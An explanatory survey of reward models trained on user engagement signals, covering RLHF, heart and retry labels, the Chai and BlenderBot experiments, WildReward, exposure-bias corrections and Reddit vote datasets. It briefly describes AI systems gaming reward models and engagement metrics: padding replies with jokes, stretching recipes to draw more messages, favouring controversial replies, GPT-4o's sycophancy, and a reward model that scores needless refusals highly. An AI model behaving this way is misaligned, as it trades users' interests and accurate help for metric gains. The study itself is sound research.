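# Engagement Metrics as Proxies for User Preference in Learned Reward Models

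## What is a reward model trained on engagement?

A reward model is a trained model that scores the output of a second system, called the policy, so that engineers can train the policy or filter its output to get higher scores. The policy is usually a language model that writes replies or a ranker that orders posts or videos. Engineers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good reply, but people react to replies all the time, and a neural network can learn to predict their reactions. A reward model trained on engagement predicts what users do in ordinary use of a product, such as clicking, leaving a heart or a thumbs-up, sending another message, or coming back the next day. Companies treat this prediction as a stand-in for what users want. How well that works depends on how accurate the prediction is and how closely the predicted reaction reflects the user's interests.

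### The usual recipe

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to build a reward model for a chatbot, and in its classic form it uses people's explicit judgments rather than engagement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to help turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, and a reward model learned to predict which reply in a pair they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its replies scored higher on the reward model. Even careful paid labels are noisy, since any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

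Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat as the statistical core of the method:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is one point higher, A's chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can show that A is preferred to B but not whether either reply is good.

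The simplest way to use the reward model's scores is best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This does not change the language model, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though engineers often also train it on the highest-scoring replies.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model and can move it far from where it started. Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible replies. The penalty is largest for replies that the starting model would almost never have written. The same measure applies to best-of-N, for which *Scaling Laws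 for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 0.6 for the best of four replies and only 5.9 for the best of a thousand.

### When users supply the labels

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on users' heart reactions, and they make this limitation their main objection to Ouyang's procedure. Contractors apply guidelines that researchers wrote, while users have their own goals and tastes. Logged reactions come from users while they are getting help with something they wanted, and in larger quantities than any annotation budget could buy.

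The labels differ, though, because a contractor has to choose among several replies, while a user typically sees one reply and can ignore it. The log therefore holds a 1 or a 0 for that reply alone, so the natural thing to predict is the probability that the reply will draw a particular reaction. Nobody has screened the users or told them what a heart should mean, and Han and colleagues warn that some feedback is adversarial.

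Most replies in the log also receive no feedback. The log records a missing reaction as 0, whether the user disliked the reply or liked it but never gives feedback. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) handles this by separating two factors in each observation, whether the user liked the reply, which nobody observes, and whether the user was going to give feedback at all.

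Suppose a chatbot shows a reply 100,000 times and receives 100 hearts. Each showing to one user is an impression, so the heart rate is 0.1% of impressions. This rate is realistic, since Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of all messages on Meta's assistant receive a heart. A perfect predictor of hearts would give this reply a score of 0.001. The other 99,900 impressions include some where the user was delighted and moved on, some where the user found the reply useless, and some where the user had already put the phone down. In practice, a chatbot seldom writes the same reply twice. Real logs look more like 100,000 different replies with one impression each, of which 100 have a heart, and the reward model has to learn from the text what those 100 have in common.

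### Behaviour, stated preference and welfare

A designer can train a reward model to predict what users do, what they say they prefer, or what is good for them. Engagement falls in the first category. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines it as a set of behaviours that users generate in the normal course of using a platform. Platforms can therefore record it without asking users anything. Stated preference is what users say, when asked, that they want or found worthwhile. Welfare is how well a person's life goes, which researchers have to assess through outcomes such as well-being, accurate beliefs or later regret.

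Suppose a man is still writing to a companion chatbot at one in the morning and sends it another forty messages, which the log records. He might say at the time that he is enjoying himself, then say at breakfast that he wishes he had gone to bed. Whether the night was bad for him depends on other facts, such as how much the lost sleep affected him and whether he had anyone else to talk to.

Engagement carries some information about value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) accept this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* and add that some actions, such as an explicit like, are better evidence than others, such as a click. But people also reply to things because they are angry, click to find out what something is, and watch addictive videos out of temptation.

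In ordinary RLHF, the contractors' rankings count as stated preferences, but they come from people other than the users. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer meant. Logged reactions come from the users themselves, but their preferences have to be inferred from their behavior because nobody asks them.

There are also intermediate targets. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) recommends that recommender systems use measures of well-being and "informed and deliberative preferences", meaning roughly what people would want once they knew the facts and had thought about it. Some philosophers hold that welfare consists entirely of satisfying such preferences. Even on that view, a heart pressed in half a second is far from an informed and deliberative preference.

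### Two ways to fail

Overoptimisation happens when training pushes the policy to a point where the reward model's score keeps rising but the metric it predicts does not. For example, developers might train a cooking assistant to earn hearts. In the old logs, replies with a small joke got more hearts than average, and the reward model has learned this pattern. The policy then learns to put three jokes in every reply. The predicted heart rate climbs from 0.1% to 0.4%, but the actual rate stays at 0.1% because users find the jokes tiresome.

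Now suppose the makers reward further messages instead. The policy learns to give a recipe one step at a time, so the cook has to write back after each step. The reward model predicts 30% more messages per user, and this prediction is correct, but the dinner is no better and is ready later. This is an example of proxy divergence, in which the metric itself rises but what users value, or their welfare, does not.

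Developers usually check changes like these with an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. A test that counts hearts would reveal the problem with the joking assistant within days. In a test that counts messages, the step-by-step assistant would look like a success, because messages really did go up. Detecting proxy divergence therefore requires measuring something other than the metric. Fresher data, a better reward model or gentler optimisation can all help against overoptimisation, but none of them fixes proxy divergence. A more accurate reward model may make it worse by finding users' weak spots more reliably.

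Writers do not always distinguish the two. Lambert uses "over-optimization" for any mismatch between a training metric and the final evaluation of interest, which covers both assistants. Both cases are also examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The best controlled evidence concerns the narrower sense. The human labels needed for a careful study were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimised policies against the smaller models using best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score for a given amount of drift from the starting policy. Its effect resembled stopping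 the training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings. The experiment cannot measure proxy divergence, because the gold model's judgments were its only standard of quality.

### From clicks to chatbots

Recommender systems worked this way long before chatbots did, ranking items by the predicted probability of a click or some other reaction. YouTube's early suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, including those with misleading thumbnails. Starting in 2012, according to Fortune (2019), the company rebuilt its service around watch time, a change that a spokeswoman said was a response to clickbait. YouTube told its video makers at the time that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers, and cited an increase in viewing as evidence that the change was working. The change was a response to proxy divergence in clicks, but watch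 time was a proxy with the same weakness, and by 2019 the company was working on another, "quality watch time". In the meantime, the predictors had become neural networks. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) traces this line of models back to a 2016 YouTube model that weighted each watched video in its training data by how long people had watched it.

The idea reached chatbots with the 2017 Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest to build bots that could hold long, engaging conversations with owners of its Echo speakers. A team at Heriot-Watt University entered Alana, a collection of smaller bots that each proposed a reply, with a ranker to choose among them. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) trained one version of the ranker on users' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how much they would like to speak with the bot again.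 They trained another only on the length of the conversation, counting every reply in a long conversation as good. Length was available for every conversation, but users rated fewer than half of them.

With equal amounts of data, the ranker trained on ratings was slightly better than the one trained on conversation length at identifying replies that users went on to praise (85% versus 82%). With more data, the ranker trained on length overtook it and reached 87%, which supports using behaviour as a training signal. But the same study found almost no correlation (0.11) between a conversation's length and the user's rating. The praise used to test the rankers also tracked length much more closely than it tracked ratings, perhaps partly because a longer conversation has more turns in which to say "great, thank you".

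Production chatbots now do this at scale. Han and colleagues' use of hearts is one example. Users' approval had already become a public issue in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic, or prone to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of the language models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's explicit goal was to increase engagement, and they checked new models with seven-day A/B tests on live users. But their main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Predictions of users' own reactions played a supporting role because the logged reactions remained noisy after extensive filtering.

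## Which user actions become labels, and what does each one measure?

A chat log is a list of timed events: the user typed something, the chatbot replied, the user pressed a button, or nothing more happened. To train a reward model on the log, engineers pick an event and write a rule that turns it into a label for each reply, usually 1 or 0. Every available event has causes besides the quality of the reply, and those causes differ between events.

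### Staying and coming back

The easiest label to collect is whether the conversation continued, because every reply gets one and users supply it without extra effort. The label needs a time limit. For Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues count a conversation as continued if the user writes back within 10 minutes. People write back because a reply was good, but also because it was wrong, incomplete or annoying, and they leave because they are bored or because they have what they came for.

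A product's slow replies and message limits also end conversations. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) report that delaying the app's replies by one second made conversations 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. Chai also limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, which produced a spike in its data at exactly 70 messages. A reward model trained to treat these endings as signs of boredom will score the chatbot's last message too low.

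Conversation length adds up the same behaviour over a whole session, and a few people account for much of the total. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. These very long conversations make the plain average unstable, so Irvine and colleagues averaged only conversations of 100 messages or fewer. This leaves out the heaviest use, and a conversation that grows from 95 messages to 105 drops out of the average.

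Return visits are closer to what a company wants. Day-30 retention is the share of new users who use the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. But each user produces this signal only once, weeks later, so it can't be traced to a particular reply. Platform growth and interface changes also affect it. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's assistant on hearts, caution that such long-term signals can be much harder to model. Both teams used retention to evaluate other signals rather than to label single replies.

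### Retries, stars, thumbs and hearts

A retry button lets the user ask for a different version of a reply. Irvine and colleagues label every retried reply as bad and every other reply as good. But some users may retry out of curiosity, and if a user gives up in disgust without retrying, the reply is still labelled good.

Star ratings are explicit, but users are generous with them. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. Of the ratings it received, 84.3% were four stars, 10.8% were three, 3.1% were two and 1.6% were one. A model that always predicted four stars would be right 84% of the time, but it would be useless for choosing between replies.

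Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models on these ratings and used each to select the replies users saw. The model that predicted "at least two stars" lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and the one that predicted "at least three" lengthened them by 9.8%. The model that predicted four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, with a margin of error twice that size. They conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than aiming for top marks, which fits the idea that people press four stars when nothing went wrong.

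Users press thumbs and hearts far less often. In Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and in only 2% of conversations. Meta's heart takes more effort, because the user must hold a finger on the message and then choose the emoji. Hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and chats where people bond with the AI, and users often leave one as a goodbye. In Han and colleagues' training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Refusals rarely got a heart, even when refusing was right.

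Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but this is still a correlation. A user who likes the product will probably both press more hearts and come back, whatever any particular reply contained. Nie and colleagues tried five signals but used only continuation and thumbs up to select training data, because those two performed consistently.

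### Why silence is not dislike

Most replies get no reaction from the user. Such a reply counts as a 0 under a heart rule but as a 1 under the retry rule.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* takes copying a reply's text as its example, and writes the label as a product of the two factors it separates:

$$Y = Y^{*} \times T$$

Y is 1 if the user copied the reply, Y* is 1 if the user liked it, and T is 1 if the user would copy it if they liked it. A copy therefore shows that Y* and T are both 1, but a missing copy shows only that at least one of them is 0.

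Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's replies, both to factual questions and in casual chat. Half of the satisfied users copy a factual answer, but only 2% copy a line of chat. The copy rates are then 40% and 1.6%, and a reward model trained to treat uncopied replies as disliked will score factual answers 25 times higher. Yet users liked 67% of the uncopied factual answers and 80% of the uncopied chat. Assuming the same satisfaction rate for all uncopied replies doesn't work either, because that rate depends on the kind of request.

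The proposed remedy trains one model of liking and another of acting, and uses them to estimate the probability that each silent user was satisfied. The resulting training objective is provably unbiased if those estimates are correct. This is a strong assumption, because the log records only the share of users who like a reply multiplied by the share of those who act on it. A copy rate of 1.6% could equally mean that 80% of users like a reply and 2% of those copy it, or that 2% like it and 80% of those copy it. The experiments simulated silence on datasets with known preferences, so they don't show how well the method separates liking from acting on a real log.

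Another approach is to record more behaviour. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tracked the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read replies to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. However, tracking gaze requires access to the user's webcam.

A click comes before the user has seen the content, so it mostly measures the appeal of the title and thumbnail. Watch time is recorded for every video, but people watch long videos for longer whatever their interest, and a viewer who loves a ten-second clip can log only ten seconds per play. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) found that among videos watched to the end, the longer ones drew more positive feedback, so finishing a short clip is weaker evidence of interest than finishing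 a long one. Apps that play videos automatically count every video as viewed, and *SWaT* (2024) points out that this undermines an older method that weights views by watch time.

### The Chai experiment

The chatbot in Irvine and colleagues' 2023 study was weak by later standards. It was GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model that they had further trained on novels. They trained the reward models, which were versions of the even smaller GPT-2, on Chai's logs. The study is still unusually informative because it tried several labels on the same live product.

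The continuation rule has a cut-off, K. In a conversation with N replies from the chatbot, the label of reply number i is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le N-K \\ 0 & \text{if } i > N-K \end{cases}$$

K = 1 marks only the last reply before the user left as bad, while K = 2 marks the last two, on the theory that the user may have already been losing interest. The published formula puts reply N − K + 1 in both the good and bad groups, evidently by mistake. K = 2 worked best among the values 1, 2, 4 and 8. The retry rule gives a reply 0 if the user asked for another version and 1 otherwise. A combined rule gives 1 only if the conversation continued and the user did not retry.

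Irvine and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of four candidate replies (best-of-N selection), which left the chatbot itself unchanged. Picking from 16 candidates instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but the team stayed with four because the cost of running the chatbot doubles each time the number of candidates does.

For the main test, Irvine and colleagues assigned new users to one of four groups for thirty days. Three groups had a reward model and the fourth had none. Each result in the table is a percentage change relative to the fourth group.

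| The reward model predicted that | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| the conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| the user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The model that predicted continuation lengthened conversations the most, but the model that predicted "no retry" raised retention twice as much while barely lengthening conversations. Combining the labels gave the highest retention, though its margin of error overlaps with that of "no retry" alone.

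Engagement metrics therefore disagree with one another, whether or not they match users' interests. A company that judged these models by conversation length would pick the one that did worst on retention. Chai's usual procedure risked this because it compared conversation lengths over about twelve hours and tested retention only for models that beat the previous best. In an earlier short test with equal amounts of data, using the continuation label had lengthened conversations by 51%, and using the retry label had lengthened them by 21%.

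The reason avoiding retries helped is less clear. The model that predicted retries did not reduce them any more than the continuation model did, so fewer retries cannot explain the difference in retention. Perhaps the two models avoided different kinds of bad reply. The study also doesn't show whether the users who stayed were glad they did, because it treats staying longer and coming back as signs of quality, on the assumption that captivated users do both.

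### Longer replies from users, or happier ones?

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, had written between August 2022 and January 2023. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict it from the conversation so far and a candidate reply. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidates, the classifier picked one, and the researchers looked at what the chosen replies were like.

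Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages or words a user would send, but dropped these signals because their classifiers got less than 60% right on a test where guessing gives 50%. The length of a whole conversation is evidently hard to predict from one reply.

For the signals that remained, paid annotators compared the new replies with BlenderBot's original ones. GPT-3.5 checked the replies for undesirable traits and agreed with the researchers on these more than 90% of the time. Each row of the table is based on about 200 replies.

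| The classifier predicted that the user's next message would | Annotators preferred new / original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| exist at all | 32% / 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| have at least 20 words | 43% / 31% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| be positive, with at least 5 words | 38% / 31.5% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| be joyful, with at least 5 words | 36.5% / 27% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

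Choosing BlenderBot replies that would keep the user writing produced more controversial replies, and annotators liked them no better than the originals. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies provoke people into answering again. Annotators liked the replies chosen to get a long answer, but choosing them also made BlenderBot less friendly. Optimising for positive sentiment or joy cut controversial replies roughly in half.

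The rise in unfriendly replies, from 9% to 12.5%, is only seven replies out of 200 and could be chance. The fall in controversial replies is better supported. Pang and colleagues also note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may steer people away from serious subjects such as injustice or a bad day. They did not test the new versions with BlenderBot's users, so the study shows which kinds of replies each classifier scores highly, but not whether people would have written more.

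### The user's next message

A user's next message can carry much more information than a button click. *WildFeedback* (2024) lists signs of satisfaction such as thanks, praise, friendly jokes and sharing personal details. Complaints can be specific, as when a user in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) objects that they had asked for only a yes or no. Follow-up messages are also fairly common, appearing in about 67% of Cider Chat conversations, compared with 2% for thumbs ratings. The conversations without a follow-up include those where the user left because the first answer was all they needed.

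How many of these messages contain feedback depends on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Nearly all of it was negative, a category that included rephrased requests and requests for clarification. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, counted more strictly. They used an AI classifier on 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free chatbot service and one of Liu and colleagues' two sources. The classifier labelled 82% of the messages neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

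Users rarely praise a chatbot's answers, and Liu and colleagues found that the requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these requests, they saw that users tend to praise a chatbot for complying with an improper request, sometimes to coax it further. Tone of voice may be no better a guide to preference. *Viola* (2021), which describes a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa, reports no correlation between sentiment scores computed from users' speech and the ratings they gave.

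Complaints are more useful but often reflect personal preferences. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had an AI model decide which corrections should apply to everyone asking the same question, and it accepted only 47.9%. When a large model revised its replies, seeing those corrections raised the share of problems it fixed from 70% to 89%. For a small model, the share rose from 26% to 53%.

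However, AI judges often missed the improvement. When only the revision that used the feedback had fixed the problem, a strong judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. This could explain why some earlier work found user feedback unhelpful. The evidence is weaker for real conversations than for errors the researchers planted. This is because another AI model decided what counted as fixed, and on real conversations it agreed with human checkers only slightly more than chance.

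### WildReward: from follow-up messages to grades

Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages to train a reward model, WildReward, without any paid comparisons. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b read each follow-up and sorted it into one of five levels: rejection, pointing out an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. They then made two repairs:

- They relabelled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a reply on a similar topic within two turns.
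- They corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal.

Finally, they threw out the remaining neutral cases, which avoids treating silence as dislike, and graded the other 186,000 examples from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

The grades have an order, but nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. WildReward therefore learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about a reply: is its grade above 1, above 2, above 3? The score adds up the three probabilities:

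$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reply scores 2.8, which is its expected grade.

The 8-billion-parameter version had mixed results on standard tests, in which a reward model has to pick the better reply. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, where the best conventional model scored 95.1%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse reply is often more polished, it beat the best conventional model by 69.7% to 62.8%. With the amount of data held fixed, examples from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

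The 572 corrected refusals, out of 186,000 labels, shifted the scores of the smaller version of WildReward strongly towards refusing. With them, the model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with only 28.5% without them. But the share of cases in which it scored a helpful answer above a needless refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

WildReward was also well calibrated when comparing two replies. After rescaling on half of the test data, its confidence that one reply was better than the other differed from its actual accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for a conventional reward model called ArmoRM. This does not show that WildReward can predict what share of users will be satisfied.

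When a user's message was unclear, gpt-oss-120b's instructions allowed it to judge the chatbot's reply directly and label a good reply as positive and a poor one as a rejection. Some of the "user feedback" may therefore be the labelling model's own judgment, which would make WildReward's agreement with standard benchmarks less surprising.

Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Meta's chatbot model Llama 3.1 8B. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt and learned to favour the highest-scoring reply over the lowest. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when ArmoRM supplied the scores. The largest gains came on two tests in which another AI model, GPT-4o mini, judged the replies, so we don't know whether WildChat's users would have complained less.

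## How are many people's reactions combined into one target?

A label belongs to one user and one reply, but a reward model gives each reply a single score for all users. The simplest way to combine labels is to count them. If a reply received k reactions in n impressions, its observed rate is k/n, and engineers can train the reward model to predict that rate.

### Small counts

Suppose a typical item on a website gets clicks from 3% of the people who see it. A new item has 3 clicks in its first 40 impressions (7.5%), and an older one has 400 clicks in 10,000 (4%). The new item's click rate is almost twice as high, but an item with a true rate of 3% will get three or more clicks in 40 impressions about 12% of the time, so more than a hundred out of a thousand typical new items would look at least this good by luck.

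The standard repair is shrinkage, which pulls each observed rate towards a typical rate, and pulls harder when there are fewer impressions:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\kappa\mu + k}{\kappa + n}$$

Here μ is the typical rate and κ is the weight it gets, measured in impressions. With μ = 3% and κ = 200, the formula adds 6 clicks and 200 impressions to every item's record. The new item falls to 9/240, or 3.75%. The older item stays at about 4.0% (406/10,200) and now ranks above the new one.

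The right value of κ depends on how much items really differ. Han, Moparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking*, describe an advertising system at the games platform Roblox and show that this value minimises the expected squared error:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma^2} - 1$$

σ is the standard deviation of the items' true rates. A prior of 200 impressions is right if true rates vary around 3% with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only 0.5 points, κ would be about 1,160 and the new item would fall to 3.15%. Nobody observes the true rates, and luck makes the observed rates vary more than the true ones. Han, Moparthi and colleagues therefore calculate how much variation luck alone would produce and subtract it.

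They also choose the typical rate separately for each item. Their system shrinks the rate for each version of an advertisement towards its campaign's rate, the campaign's rate towards the rate for the advertised game, and so on up to the platform average. A version that nobody has seen starts with its campaign's rate.

Most chatbot replies have only one impression, so shrinking each reply's own reaction rate toward a prior would give an estimate close to the prior. The reward model has to pool similar replies instead. When a reply has many impressions, engineers can train directly on its reaction count k and impression count n using a binomial likelihood, a loss function that gives larger samples more weight.

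### Who saw the item

Reactions also depend on who saw an item and where it appeared. People are more likely to notice the first search result than the tenth, and a recommender shows jazz mostly to jazz fans. This distortion is called exposure bias, and more data doesn't remove it.

Suppose a video site has 10,000 users and shows a jazz clip to most of its jazz fans but few others:

| | Users | Chance of being shown the clip | Users shown | Clicks |
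|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz fans | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 | 180 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 0.1 | 900 | 18 |

The observed rate is 198 clicks in 1,800 impressions, or 11%. Inverse-propensity weighting estimates what the rate would have been if everyone had seen the clip, by dividing each click by the probability that the user would see it:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

N is the number of users, c_i is 1 if user i clicked and 0 otherwise, and p_i is user i's probability of seeing the clip (the propensity). Each click is divided by p_i so that it also represents similar users who never saw the clip. The fans' 180 clicks count as 180/0.9 = 200 and the others' 18 clicks count as 18/0.1 = 180, which gives 380/10,000, or 3.8%.

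The site should expect about 11% if it keeps showing the clip to the same mix of people, and 3.8% if it puts the clip on everyone's front page. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives a more general formula that covers cases in between by also multiplying each click by the probability that the new system would show the item.

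In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) applied the method to search results, where p_i is the chance that a user looks at a result in a given position. They estimated these chances by moving random results to the top in a small experiment. They proved that the weighted estimate is right on average if every relevant result has some chance of being seen.

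When the chance of showing someone the clip is small, a single estimate can be far off, even though the method is right on average. Suppose the site had shown the clip to only 9 of the 9,000 other users, a probability of 0.001. If 2% of them would click, as before, then 83% of the time none of the nine clicks, and the estimate is 2%. If one does, that click counts as 1,000 and the estimate rises to 12%. The average over many repetitions is still 3.8%, but the site has only one log to estimate from.

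Engineers often set a minimum value for the propensities, a technique that *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) calls propensity clipping. With a minimum of 0.01, a single click would raise the estimate only from 2% to 3%. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but too low on average. A second fix, doubly robust estimation, starts with a model's predictions for everyone and uses the weighted reactions to correct them. Its estimate is correct on average if either the predictions or the propensities are correct.

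The same weighting can correct for users who like a reply but seldom react, with p as the chance that a satisfied user reacts. In simulations, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* found that this plain version helped little. On one dataset it explained 6% of the variation in users' true preferences, compared with 12% for counting silence as dislike. On two others it did slightly better than that baseline. The paper's proposed method, which models liking and reacting separately, explained 31% on the first dataset and 52% and 79% on the others.

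No weighting can recover reactions to replies that the old chatbot never wrote, so someone has to show such replies to users. For advertisements, the Roblox system draws a random value from each version's range of plausible rates and ranks the versions by those values, so it sometimes shows versions that few users have seen. In a replay of old traffic, this raised the predicted rate at which users entered the advertised game by 8.1% over picking one version per campaign at random. Always ranking by the best estimate raised it by 9.5%. Exploring reduced the immediate gain, but a replay can't measure what the system would have gained later from the new data.

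### Votes as training data

Public forums already combine many people's reactions, since members vote answers up or down. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from Anthropic, used these votes to pretrain reward models before fine-tuning them on much smaller sets of comparisons. For answers on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the score was

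$$\text{score} = \text{round}\left(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\right)$$

plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer. Answers with negative votes scored −1. An answer with 3 upvotes therefore scores 2, and answers with 100 and 120 both score 7. Acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes. The researchers then paired answers to the same question that had different scores, which gave 5.8 million training pairs. On Reddit they simply took the comment with more upvotes as the better one, for another 1.1 million.

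This pretraining helped models with more than about a billion parameters learn from as few as 500 later comparisons. It worked better when the researchers split each pair into two judgments, that the winner was good and that the loser was bad. They suspected that the model later has to unlearn a forum's exact ranking.

The Anthropic recipe does not correct for exposure, although earlier Reddit comments have more time to collect votes. Researchers at Stanford addressed this in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which has 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities. They kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted no earlier than the other. For example, if a comment from noon has 80 points and one from 9 a.m. has 60, the noon comment counts as preferred. If the scores were reversed, they would drop the pair, because the extra time could explain the earlier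 comment's higher score. One line of the dataset's documentation states this rule backwards. The rule does not require estimating exposure, but it discards many pairs.

Some bias remains because Reddit displays popular comments more prominently, and people are more likely to upvote a comment that already has a high score. When a user asked about this in *Is sorting method considered during data collection?* (2023), the dataset's makers replied that a later comment must have overcome these advantages at some point, so the direction of the preference is valid. They agreed that the score itself is a biased measure of how much people like a comment. They recommend training on pairs where one score is at least twice the other, which gave better accuracy from less data.

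The timing rule may itself favor longer comments, because the preferred comment is almost always the later one and long comments take longer to write. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that length predicted the preferred answer better in SHP than in Anthropic's helpfulness data, though it attributes this to the different make-up of the two datasets.

SHP is still in use, for example in the alignment experiments of *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds StackExchange. Other work has changed what researchers do with the votes. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replaced the verdict that one comment won with a shrunken share of the votes:

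$$\frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

With c = 1, a comment with 101 votes against 9 gets a target of 0.91, and one with 15 against 14 gets 0.52. Ordinary training treats both as certain wins. On SHP, using these targets raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against its starting version from 42% to 52%, but the gain for a smaller model was within the margin of error. The formula counts each vote as a choice between the two comments, although a Reddit user can upvote both or see only one.

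The closest successor to Anthropic's method is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. It trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. In a preliminary test with 800,000 pairs from each forum, models trained on StackExchange scored 84% on RewardBench, compared with 77% for Reddit and 69% for Quora. Training on pairs from the mathematics board alone gave 83%, so the models were learning something more general than each community's tastes.

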